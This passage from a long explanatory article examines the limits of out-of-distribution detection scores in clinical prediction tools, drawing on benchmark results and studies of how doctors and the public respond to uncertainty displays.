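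The screen now shows a high risk and flags the patient as very unusual. Both warnings come from the same missing decimal point, so neither confirms the other. Correcting the entry brings the risk back to 6% and, if nothing else is unusual, removes the flag.

An out-of-distribution flag can make a high predicted risk less believable. In an invented example, a model correctly puts 1,000 hospital patients in a high-risk group, of whom 30% return to intensive care. The flag marks 5% of this group, at the same rate for patients who return and those who don't. Another 100 patients have a true risk of 6%, but a misplaced decimal point in their data makes the model rate them high-risk and also triggers the flag. Of the 150 flagged patients rated high-risk, about 21 (14%) return, compared with 30% of the unflagged ones.

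| Warnings | Patients | Return to intensive care | Share who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk only | 950 | 285 | 30% |
| High risk and a flag | 150 | 21 | 14% |

Two thirds of the patients with both warnings are in that group because of a typing error, so patients in the group are, on average, less than half as likely to return as those with only the high-risk warning.

The extreme value can also be real. A true potassium of 7.5 is dangerous, and it would raise both the predicted risk and the out-of-distribution score. The flag wouldn't be more evidence that the patient is in danger, because the high potassium would account for both warnings. It also wouldn't be a reason to dismiss the predicted risk.

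Software can help show whether a high predicted risk and a high OOD score have the same source by replacing the potassium value with a typical one and recalculating both. If both return to normal, the doctor has one value to verify. A repeat blood test would provide independent evidence about that value, which the OOD flag does not.

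## Why a low score does not show that a prediction is safe

A low OOD score means that a patient's recorded data look ordinary to one particular detector. It is easy to read more into it, because each step of the following argument sounds reasonable:

1. The tool did not flag this patient.
2. So the patient resembles the patients in the training data.
3. So the accuracy that the developers measured applies to this patient.
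4. So the doctor can rely on this prediction.

A prediction can be wrong even if its score is low. Detectors miss many unfamiliar patients, outcomes can change while patients look the same, and a model that is accurate on average can still make many wrong predictions.

### Unfamiliar patients whom detectors miss

The number of unfamiliar patients a detector catches depends mostly on how different they are. In their 2023 benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested 24 scores on two intensive care databases, eICU with 54,826 patients and MIMIC-IV with 18,180. The table gives the highest AUROC any score reached on each shift. The last column converts that AUROC into the number of unfamiliar patients, out of 100, that a 95th percentile threshold would flag, assuming that scores for familiar and unfamiliar patients follow normal distributions with the same spread. A score no better than chance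 would flag five.

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best AUROC | Flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 | 100 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 99 |
| MIMIC-IV, first admitted to the cardiovascular unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 0.80 | 32 |
| eICU, Caucasian | eICU, other ethnicities | 0.61 | 11 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, 70 or younger | 0.57 | 8 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, 70 or younger | 0.52 | 6 |

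For the age split in eICU, every score had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.52, so none did noticeably better than guessing. The table also overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because a hospital can't pick the best score after seeing which shift occurs. The normalizing flow separated MIMIC-IV patients from eICU patients perfectly, but its AUROC for the cardiovascular unit was 0.32. It tended to score patients from other units as closer to its training data than patients from the unit it was trained on.

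*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which reused the eICU splits, explains that the benchmark removes the variable used for the split. In the age test, the detectors therefore had to recognise younger patients from their other data. A detector that sees age would probably do much better on this shift. The benchmark is a better guide to differences that the record leaves out, such as a treatment the patient received before admission.

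Azizmalayeri and colleagues also note that the two groups may overlap a great deal. If so, the model may work just as well for the younger patients, in which case failing to flag them would do no harm. Even then, the lack of a flag would not be evidence that a patient belongs to the training population.

The near-perfect results for far shifts may not carry over to every new hospital either. The data included how many times staff had recorded each measurement, so a detector may have identified the other database partly from these counts.

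### What newer tests have found

Canevaro and colleagues tried a new kind of detector on the same patients. It compares a trained network with an untrained copy. Training changes only the parts of this network that familiar values activate, so the detector treats a patient as unfamiliar if their data mostly activates unchanged parts. The AUROC for age was 0.505, still about chance. For ethnicity it was 0.614, compared with 0.611 for the best score in 2023.

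*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detection methods for medical images on 14 datasets. Its three benchmarks use networks that classify cells on tumour slides, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.96 for near shifts, which may make the problem seem closer to solved than it is.

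That method adds up Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network. It weights the layers using examples that include unfamiliar images, which a hospital facing a new kind of patient would not have. It also seems to respond mainly to differences in scanners and stains. It separated the familiar slides almost perfectly from slides that differed in species, cell type, scanner and institution, but it did much worse when only the cell type differed, even though a change in the patient's disease may matter more to a doctor than a change of scanner.

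The second-best method averaged 0.81 for near shifts but only 0.63 on the tumour slides. Some far shifts were also hard to detect. For the surgical instrument network, the far images showed bowel polyps and eye operations, and the methods ranked second to fourth had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.57 on these images. The same methods scored 0.76 to 0.81 on other abdominal operations, which should have been harder to tell from the familiar ones.

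Scores based on the network's confidence did worst. The network's average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar instrument as a grasper, but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments in pig kidney operations. A confidence score would therefore have rated the robotic instruments as more familiar.

Some of the published figures may also be too high because of how researchers split their data. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data by comparing each new row with labelled examples. Each row belongs to an "entity", such as a seller on a website, and a random split puts rows from the same entity in both the examples and the test cases. When the researchers used test cases from new entities instead, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points. Their tables are not clinical, but the same problem can arise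 with medical data.

In one of the paper's tables, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.51 for known classes from new entities, and 0.76 for a class absent from its training data. The hospital equivalent would be a disease missing from the training data getting a lower confidence-based OOD score than an ordinary case from a new ward. A distance score was much better at finding the unknown class (an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.18 for confidence), but it also tended to flag ordinary cases from new entities.

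Wu and colleagues' method holds out whole entities to learn how ordinary cases from new sources should score. On 14 tables, its AUROC was 7.4 points higher than a carefully tuned nearest-neighbour score's. Hospitals could similarly test a detector on whole hospitals that its developers had held out, instead of on a random sample of patients.

### The invisible gorilla effect

A detector does not always catch the strangest inputs first. In a psychology experiment, people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in out-of-distribution detectors for images.

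Researchers trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using 25,266 photographs without pen marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors could identify photographs that contained ink or a colour chart. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though black ink looks less like a reddish-brown lesion and so should be easier to detect. The pattern remained when the researchers digitally swapped the colours of the charts, so it was not just due to other differences between the photographs in which each colour appeared.

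A second experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and then added small squares to the images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect. So the changes a detector can pick up depend partly on which image features its network has learned to use.

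The blood pressure example helps explain why. The sum of the two pressures counted for less than their difference because the sum varied more among the training patients. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the same happens with colour. The network's features vary widely along the directions that respond to colour, so even a large colour change adds little to the score. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but the researchers needed examples of the marks they wanted to detect to find those directions.

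The effect appeared in most of the 40 methods the researchers tested. On average, the AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones by 7.1 points in methods based on the network's internal features and 1.5 points in those based on confidence. The problem is limited to small marks. They left out charts that covered 10% or more of the image because detectors caught those well whatever their colour.

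Ink marks that are harder to detect can still affect the diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on images with black ink than on familiar images, and 20 points lower with purple ink. Across ink colours, the drop in accuracy was only weakly related to how well the Mahalanobis score detected the ink. A low score was therefore poor evidence that the ink had not affected the diagnosis.

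### Scores that answer a different question

Li and colleagues argue that failures like these are built into any score that relies on a classifier. Such a score measures whether the classifier's internal features are unusual or its label is uncertain, not whether the input comes from a different population.

Their network that placed dogs among the cats illustrates the problem with features, as the AUROC for detecting dogs was only 0.537. The problem with confidence appeared in 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With confidence-type scores, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

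Larger networks can learn richer features without fully separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues estimated the best separation a network's features allow by giving a simple classifier labelled examples of both kinds of image. With a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set. No score that uses only those features could be expected to close that gap, and the actual detectors did worse.

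Another approach is to add a class for "anything else". In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A hospital that trains a detector on known kinds of unusual patients could have the same problem with a new kind.

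Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed, which seems too strong for far shifts. In the intensive care benchmark, a Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features separated eICU patients from MIMIC-IV patients with an AUROC of 0.997. Their argument is more convincing for near shifts, where the classifier's task often doesn't require it to learn the features that would reveal the difference. An autoencoder avoids this objection because it learns to reproduce the whole record, but it did no better on the eICU age split, with an AUROC of 0.50.

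### Why no detector can catch every shift

Better detectors will not remove the problem completely, because any single score discards information. According to a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues, restated in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, if patients with the same score can differ, then some other population has exactly the same distribution of scores as the training population. The detector flags both populations equally often, so its flags do not distinguish them.

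In the example with two blood pressures, changing the sign of both standardised values leaves the Mahalanobis distance the same, so a patient at (−1, −1) has the same score as one at (1, 1). Suppose a second hospital's patients match the training patients, except that everyone with a below-average sum of the two pressures is replaced by a patient with the opposite standardised values. The mean pressure there is about 131/83 instead of 120/75, but the scores have exactly the same distribution, so a 95th percentile threshold flags 5% of patients at both hospitals.

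A different population can even look more typical than the training patients. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives the example of outsiders that have the same average as the familiar cases but less spread. Suppose a third hospital uses drug infusions to keep every patient's pressure close to 120/75, so that the values vary half as much as in the training data. The 95th percentile threshold would then flag only about six patients in a million, although every patient is on a treatment that few of the training patients may have had.

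Zhang and Wischik conclude that finding outliers and finding patients from another population are different tasks. A patient from another population is not necessarily an outlier, because similar patients may be common in the training data.

Other theorists have asked whether any method could learn to detect outsiders from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that this is impossible in general if outsiders can be anything, including patients who overlap with the familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it can remain impossible even if the two populations never overlap, however much training data there is. Any finite set of patients leaves gaps, and the data alone do not show whether a new patient who falls in a gap comes from the familiar population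 or is an outsider.

Detection becomes possible if we assume, for example, that every outsider is more than some fixed distance from every familiar patient. If the detector accepts a new patient only when a training patient lies within that distance, it will never accept an outsider, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar patients as the training data grow.

This assumption describes far shifts and helps explain why detectors do so well on them. It is unrealistic for most near shifts, because a patient of 68 can easily have the same laboratory values as one of 72. The impossibility proofs concern the worst case, so a detector may still work in a particular hospital, but nobody can guarantee that it will catch every kind of unfamiliar patient without assuming something about what those patients are like.

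### The same patients with different outcomes

Even if a detector caught every patient whose data were unfamiliar, the model's tested accuracy might not apply to the remaining patients, because of concept shift.

For example, suppose a hospital closes the unit where patients used to spend a day or two between intensive care and an ordinary ward. Patients leaving intensive care have the same ages, blood pressures and laboratory values as before, but they now get less supervision, and their risk of returning rises from 6% to 12%. The model still predicts 6%, so among 950 unflagged patients it predicts 57 returns, but 114 occur.

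The OOD score cannot detect this because it depends only on the patients' data. The tool flags the same number and kinds of patients as it did before the unit closed. This holds for any score and threshold, so a better detector would not help.

A new disease can have the same effect if it looks like an old one, such as a new virus that produces the same X-rays as ordinary pneumonia. Anthony and colleagues describe this kind of shift, in which new classes appear while the distribution of the inputs stays about the same. The overestimated risks of heart surgery patients in Amsterdam may be a real case of concept shift.

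Many concept shifts go undetected only because the data leave out a relevant variable. If the data included where each patient went after intensive care, the closure would change that variable, and a score that used it could rise. But developers can't record everything that affects an outcome, and they may not know in advance what will change.

The hospital can find the error by comparing predictions with outcomes. If 100 patients each had a true risk of 6%, the chance of 12 or more returning would be less than 2%, so even a fairly small group can give a warning. But the outcomes arrive too late to help the patients in that group.

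### From average accuracy to one patient

Now suppose that nothing has changed and the tested accuracy does apply. A model that gives yes-or-no answers is right for 95% of unflagged patients. If the tool scores 1,000 patients and flags 50, about 48 of the 950 unflagged patients still get a wrong answer, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the other 902.

Most of the model's errors may well be among unflagged patients, because there are so many more of them. If the error rate is 15% for flagged patients and 5% for unflagged patients, the model makes seven or eight errors among the 50 flagged patients, and about 86% of all its errors are among unflagged patients. In Dario and colleagues' test on runway images, about 80% of the network's errors were on images that the image-based monitor had not flagged.

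The 48 errors could also be the ones that matter most. If 5% of the unflagged patients return to intensive care, a model that predicts "will not return" for everyone is right 95% of the time but wrong about every patient who returns, and those are the patients the tool is meant to find.

Accuracy can also differ between groups. Suppose 855 of the 950 unflagged patients are recovering from planned surgery, with an error rate of 3%, and the other 95 have severe infections, with an error rate of 23%. The model makes about 26 errors in the first group and 22 in the second, so its overall accuracy is 95%. But its prediction for an unflagged patient with a severe infection has a nearly one in four chance of being wrong.

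Overall accuracy also depends on how common each group is. If another hospital has 475 unflagged patients of each kind, the same model makes about 124 errors and its accuracy falls to 87%. These patients may all resemble the training data, which included both kinds. Only the mix has changed, and a score calculated for each patient separately may not reflect that.

If the model instead gives each of the 950 patients a risk of 6% and is perfectly calibrated, about 57 of them will return. A doctor can't conclude from a low OOD score that a particular patient is not among the 57.

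### A tool is not safe just because it has a detector

Developers and hospital managers may make a broader version of the same mistake by treating the detector as proof that the whole tool is safe. Detectors can catch some problems that a doctor who sees only the predicted risk might miss. They can stop a chest X-ray from reaching software meant for photographs of the retina, and in the intensive care benchmark they identified patients from another database almost perfectly.

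Out-of-distribution scores also detect many gross data errors, provided the hospital chooses a suitable score. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied a single value in eICU records by 1,000, the best scores had an AUROC of about 0.91. When they multiplied it by 10, the best AUROC was 0.84. The scores probably missed some errors because multiplying a value close to zero changes it little.

Overconfidence made some confidence scores perform worse than chance here. For the simplest network, the AUROC of the standard confidence score fell from 0.41 at a factor of 10 to 0.14 at a factor of 1,000. A hospital would have been better off with simple limits on each value than with this detector.

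Published results may also be better than those a hospital will get. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the methods on samples from the same near-shift datasets that they used for testing, and Anthony and colleagues reported each method at its best settings. Both choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but a hospital has to choose its settings before it knows which shift it will face, so its own results are likely to be worse.

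Training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can make its predictions worse. One common technique trains a classifier to be uncertain about a sample of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar objects under changed conditions. For mild shifts, such as scans from another hospital, they suggest that a model that stays accurate may be more useful than one that flags the difference.

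### What the absence of a flag does support

An unflagged patient is somewhat less likely to be unfamiliar than an unscored one, and how much less depends on the detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 came from outside the training population. A 95th percentile threshold that flags 60% of them leaves eight among the 939 unflagged patients, so an unflagged patient has a 0.9% chance of being unfamiliar, compared with 2% for an unscored patient. If the 20 differ only as subtly as the younger eICU patients did, the threshold flags about one of them. An unflagged patient's chance of being unfamiliar is then still about 2%, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that the patient is familiar.

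The hospital's mix of patients also matters. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were unfamiliar, the threshold that catches 60% of them would miss 80, so nearly one in ten of the 840 unflagged patients would be unfamiliar.

A low score can also be evidence against particular problems, if tests have shown that the detector catches them. For instance, it may be good evidence that nobody has typed a potassium of 45 instead of 4.5. A screen could therefore display "no unusual values found in the recorded data" for an unflagged patient. A green tick beside the predicted risk would mislead doctors, who could easily take it as approval of the prediction.

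## How doctors and patients respond to the score

An OOD score helps a patient only if someone uses it to make a better decision, and there is little evidence on whether that happens. In the main study of a displayed OOD score, members of the public said how much they trusted a diagnosis. Most studies with clinicians used other measures of uncertainty.

### A "confidence score" for the public

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) addresses consumer health apps, whose users collect the data themselves and may photograph a mole in poor light or record the room instead of their lungs. The researchers took three existing models, which identify skin lesions in photographs, abnormal lung sounds in recordings and Parkinson's disease in movement data. They turned the OOD score for each input into a "confidence score"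 from 0 to 100.

A high confidence score means that the input looks familiar. The scale bends at the 95th percentile threshold, so 95% of familiar inputs get 90 or more, and the number falls much faster beyond that point. If s is the OOD score, m the lowest score among familiar inputs and λ the threshold, the rule is roughly

confidence = 100 − 10(s − m)/(λ − m) when s ≤ λ,

confidence = 90 − 90(s − λ)/(λ − m) when s > λ,

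and anything below 0 becomes 0. In the blood pressure example, m is close to 0 and λ is 6.0. The patient with 150/95 has a squared distance of 4.4 and would get a confidence score of 93. The patient with 150/55 has a squared distance of 40 and would get 0.

"Confidence" is a poor name for this number, because someone who sees "93" next to "melanoma" could easily take it for a 93% chance that the diagnosis is correct.

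The 192 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each saw 24 simulated results, half of them with a confidence score, and read on the screen that every model was 90% accurate. After each result, they rated how much they trusted it and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

#### Reading the effect sizes

The confidence score affected trust with an effect size (r) of 0.475 when the score was high and 0.317 when it was low. For willingness to make a medical decision, the effect sizes were 0.200 and 0.158. r is the standardised result of a statistical test divided by the square root of the number of observations. It is 0 when adding the score shifts people's answers up as much as down, and it grows as the shift becomes more consistent.

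By a common rule of thumb, an r of 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. The confidence score therefore had a medium to nearly large effect on trust, but a small one on willingness to act. An r of 0.475 does not mean that trust rose by 47.5% or that 47.5% of participants changed their minds.

Park and colleagues conclude that people trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low, but their figures cast doubt on the finding for low scores. The effect on trust for all results together was 0.393, about halfway between the separate effects for the two kinds of score, 0.475 and 0.317. If high scores had raised trust and low scores had reduced it, the two shifts would have largely cancelled out, leaving a combined effect much closer to 0. The combined effect on willingness to decide, 0.178, follows the same pattern. The researchers may have reversed the answers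 for low scores before combining them, but they don't mention doing so. If they didn't, even a low score may have made people trust the result more.

Low scores also always came with unfamiliar inputs, so participants could sometimes see for themselves that something was wrong. The study therefore can't show whether they would have believed a misleading score. The researchers suggest assigning scores at random to investigate this. They also note that the scenarios were hypothetical and nobody faced any consequences.

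In one task that had right answers, participants looked at five inputs and picked those for which they thought the model would have a high confidence score. Their choices matched the correct ones with a Jaccard index of 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data. This index is the number of items that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if two images are correct, someone who picks both and one wrong image scores 2/3. The results suggest that people learned fairly well which inputs the detector would accept, but the task did not test whether they could recognise a wrong diagnosis.

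### High scores for wrong diagnoses

Trusting a high score makes sense only if the diagnoses that come with it are usually right. The detector tests in the same study suggest that they would often be wrong. The skin model was right about 92% of images from the collection used to train it, but only 74% of images from another collection, ISIC 2017. At the 95% threshold, the Mahalanobis detector flagged about 10% of the ISIC images, while a detector that flagged images at random would have caught 5%. Most of the ISIC images would therefore have had a confidence score of 90 or more.

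The 74% is the accuracy on the whole ISIC collection, including the flagged images. Park and colleagues give no figure for the unflagged images alone, but a range can be calculated from the other numbers. Out of 1,000 ISIC images, the model gets 260 wrong and the detector flags 101. The other 899 would include 159 errors if every flagged image were an error, and 260 if none were. So between 18% and 29% of the unflagged diagnoses, which have a high confidence score, would be wrong, compared with 8% of all diagnoses on familiar images.

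Another detector, which checks how the network's internal features vary together, did better, catching 26% of the ISIC images. But about three quarters of them would still have had a high score.

The lung sound model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different stethoscope, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 46% of those recordings. The other 54% would have received a high confidence score. Even if they included every correct diagnosis, at least 96% of the diagnoses with a high score would have been wrong.

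The skin model labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these gross mistakes. Most people would probably notice without a detector that they had photographed a face instead of a mole, but they have no similar way of knowing that a stethoscope differs from the one used to record the training data.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors can check a prediction against what they know about the patient, so they may respond differently from the public. But they are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the research, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had supplied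 the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but it doesn't measure how often such advice misleads them in practice, because systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than this one did.

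An OOD score would probably not have protected these radiologists. The researchers chose which suggestions to make wrong, so the errors were not necessarily related to how unusual the images were.

A missing warning can mislead as well. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually large number of AI errors, but it suggests that doctors may treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. That would be a problem for an OOD score because most patients get no flag.

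Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from experience when to ignore a tool. They gave 105 doctors an imaginary drug and 60 fictitious patients, each of whom an AI had supposedly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to the drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw the outcome.

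They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. These labels were not OOD flags, but doctors may find it just as hard to discover that a flag is uninformative, especially if they see few flagged patients and learn the outcomes days later.

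#### Too little trust

Doctors can also reject good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists mostly kept to their own judgement. They switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and it was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described overreliance on AI or related biases, but others found that clinicians had little trust in AI and dismissed alerts.

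A flag could therefore help a doctor who accepts nearly every prediction, by giving them a reason to pause. It could also do harm, because it gives a doctor who already ignores correct predictions another reason to ignore them.

### A score close to an OOD score

Searches of PubMed and arXiv turned up no trial that showed clinicians an explicit OOD warning and measured their decisions. The closest study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), presents its score as "uncertainty". The method rebuilds each input from the prediction model's internal features, as an autoencoder would, and weights each part of the reconstruction error by its importance to the prediction. The result works as an OOD score, since it separated familiar blood cell images from those in another collection with an AUROC of 0.997.

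Five medical experts saw nine blood cell images, each with the model's prediction and its uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. Three predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance. That is plausible, but the 12 responses in which experts agreed with a wrong prediction don't show whether they ignored high scores. In half of the 30 responses, the prediction was wrong but the score was low, so an expert who trusted the score would have agreed with the prediction. All 12 could have come from those cases. The study also had no group without the score, so the score may have reduced agreement with wrong predictions,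 increased it or made no difference.

The experts then saw which parts of each image had raised the score, and reported whether this changed their confidence in the prediction. Their confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty, but the results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction, and each time they said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. Explaining why a case is difficult can apparently make a wrong answer more convincing, perhaps because experts infer that the model responded to the right features.

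### Other measures of uncertainty

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested a heat map instead of a single number. Their network outlines infected areas on spine scans. They ran it many times on each scan with different parts switched off at random, then coloured the areas where the results were least certain. The map shows how consistent the network's output is across runs, which is different from how unusual the patient is.

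Nine physicians each reviewed 30 cases, half with the map and half without. The map raised their average trust in the outlines from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut the average review time from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among the three residents, the least experienced group.

A useful map should raise physicians' trust in good outlines and lower it in poor ones. The study used equal numbers of good, middling and poor outlines, but Duan and colleagues report trust only by seniority, not by outline quality, so the study does not show that trust matched the quality of the outlines. The physicians also rated the outlines slightly higher with the map (3.7 instead of 3.4), although the map does not improve the outlines, which looks more like general approval than better judgement.

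Physicians could have used the uncertainty map to judge the outlines. The network misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest. The map also marked the faulty area in 80% of obvious failures. But the researchers do not report whether the physicians noticed the faults, and shorter reviews are an advantage only if they did.

The format of the score may matter too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on skin cancer screening in which frequencies (such as "3 in 10") helped people rely on the model more appropriately and weakened confirmation bias. In another study it describes, 17 lay people seemed to reason more carefully when they saw uncertainty information. These results give some support for writing "about 1 in 20 ordinary patients gets this warning" instead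 of "95th percentile". However, knowing how often a model errs is easier to act on than knowing how often patients look unusual.

Reminding doctors to be careful may not be enough. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested prompts asking physicians to consider how far to trust an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, and found no significant effect on the physicians' accuracy. Doctors' confidence is also a poor guide to whether the AI is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

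### Hiding the prediction

A tool can also withhold a doubtful prediction instead of adding a warning to it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and measured whether they chose the right treatments. The cases came from 45 patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each condition has its own treatment, so clinicians had to make three treatment decisions for every patient.

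The clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had chosen to hide, nearly always because it was wrong. One group saw all the predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the chosen ones. The table covers only the decisions affected by the chosen predictions.

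| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw them. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the overall difference between 62% and 55% was not.

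Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have read it as "no diagnosis". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the hidden ones. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may explain the difference, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

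An OOD score would probably be worse at choosing which predictions to hide than the system in this experiment. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. In the earlier example, the model was wrong on 14% of flagged patients, so if every flagged prediction were hidden, 86% of the hidden predictions would be correct. Most of the wrong predictions would also stay visible.

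### What patients may make of it

Even less is known about patients. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital. Of the men, 45% were willing to have AI used in their diagnosis, 45% were uncertain and 10% were unwilling. Many of the patients interviewed wanted a doctor to remain responsible for the decision. Nobody saw an uncertainty score, so the study can't show whether one would have reassured the uncertain group.

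One radiologist in the study complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". An OOD flag does not fully answer this complaint, because a flagged prediction can still be right. Hearing "the computer has not seen anyone like you" could also frighten a patient. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), on dementia care, warns that uncertainty flags could cause alarm fatigue, undue doubt in clinicians, and more anxiety in patients and families. This warning is an opinion, not a trial result, but it is a good reason to test the wording with patients before using it.

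### Which displays researchers have tested

The studies that changed what people saw on the screen measured quite different things.

| Study | Participants | Display | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 192 lay people | "Confidence score" from 0 to 100, based on an OOD score | Trust and willingness to decide |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 medical experts | "Uncertainty score", followed by an explanation | Agreement and change in confidence |
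| Duan and colleagues | 9 physicians | Heat map of the network's uncertainty | Trust, rated quality and review time |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians | "The model defers to you" | Correct treatments and diagnoses |

Only the deferral study measured whether decisions were correct, and its message did not depend on an OOD score. None of the four studies tested a percentile, the words "unusual patient" or a comparison with similar training patients. The earlier example message, which explains that a blood pressure of 150/55 is unusual, is therefore also untested.

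Even measuring whether doctors decide correctly may be too narrow. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that experiments often force doctors to accept or reject a prediction, when in practice they might order another test or arrange an early follow-up. The best response to an OOD flag may be to correct a typing error or repeat a blood test. A trial that records only whether the doctor followed the prediction would miss the benefit of doing so.

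A trial would also have to count the correct predictions that doctors reject because of a flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool flagged 61, of whom about nine had wrong predictions and 52 had right ones. Suppose doctors would have followed every prediction if there were no flags. If the flags led them to correct three of the nine errors but reject five of the 52 right predictions, they would make two more wrong decisions than they would have without the flags, even if they trusted the tool more.

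## Choosing a threshold and deciding what follows a flag

A percentile threshold determines how many ordinary patients get a flag, but it can't show whether acting on the flag is worthwhile. That depends on how often predictions at that score are harmfully wrong, how bad those errors are, how many of them someone would catch, and how much time and money checking takes. Two hospitals with the same tool can therefore have good reasons to choose different thresholds.

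### When a review is worth its cost

Let q(s) be the chance that a patient with OOD score s has a harmful error, meaning a wrong prediction that would lead to worse care. Let r be the share of such errors that a review would catch in time, H the harm from one error and C the cost of one review. Reviewing the patient is worthwhile when

q(s) × r × H > C, which is the same as q(s) > C / (r × H).

H and C must be in the same unit, so the hospital has to put a price on harm. The example below uses euros, and all its figures are invented.

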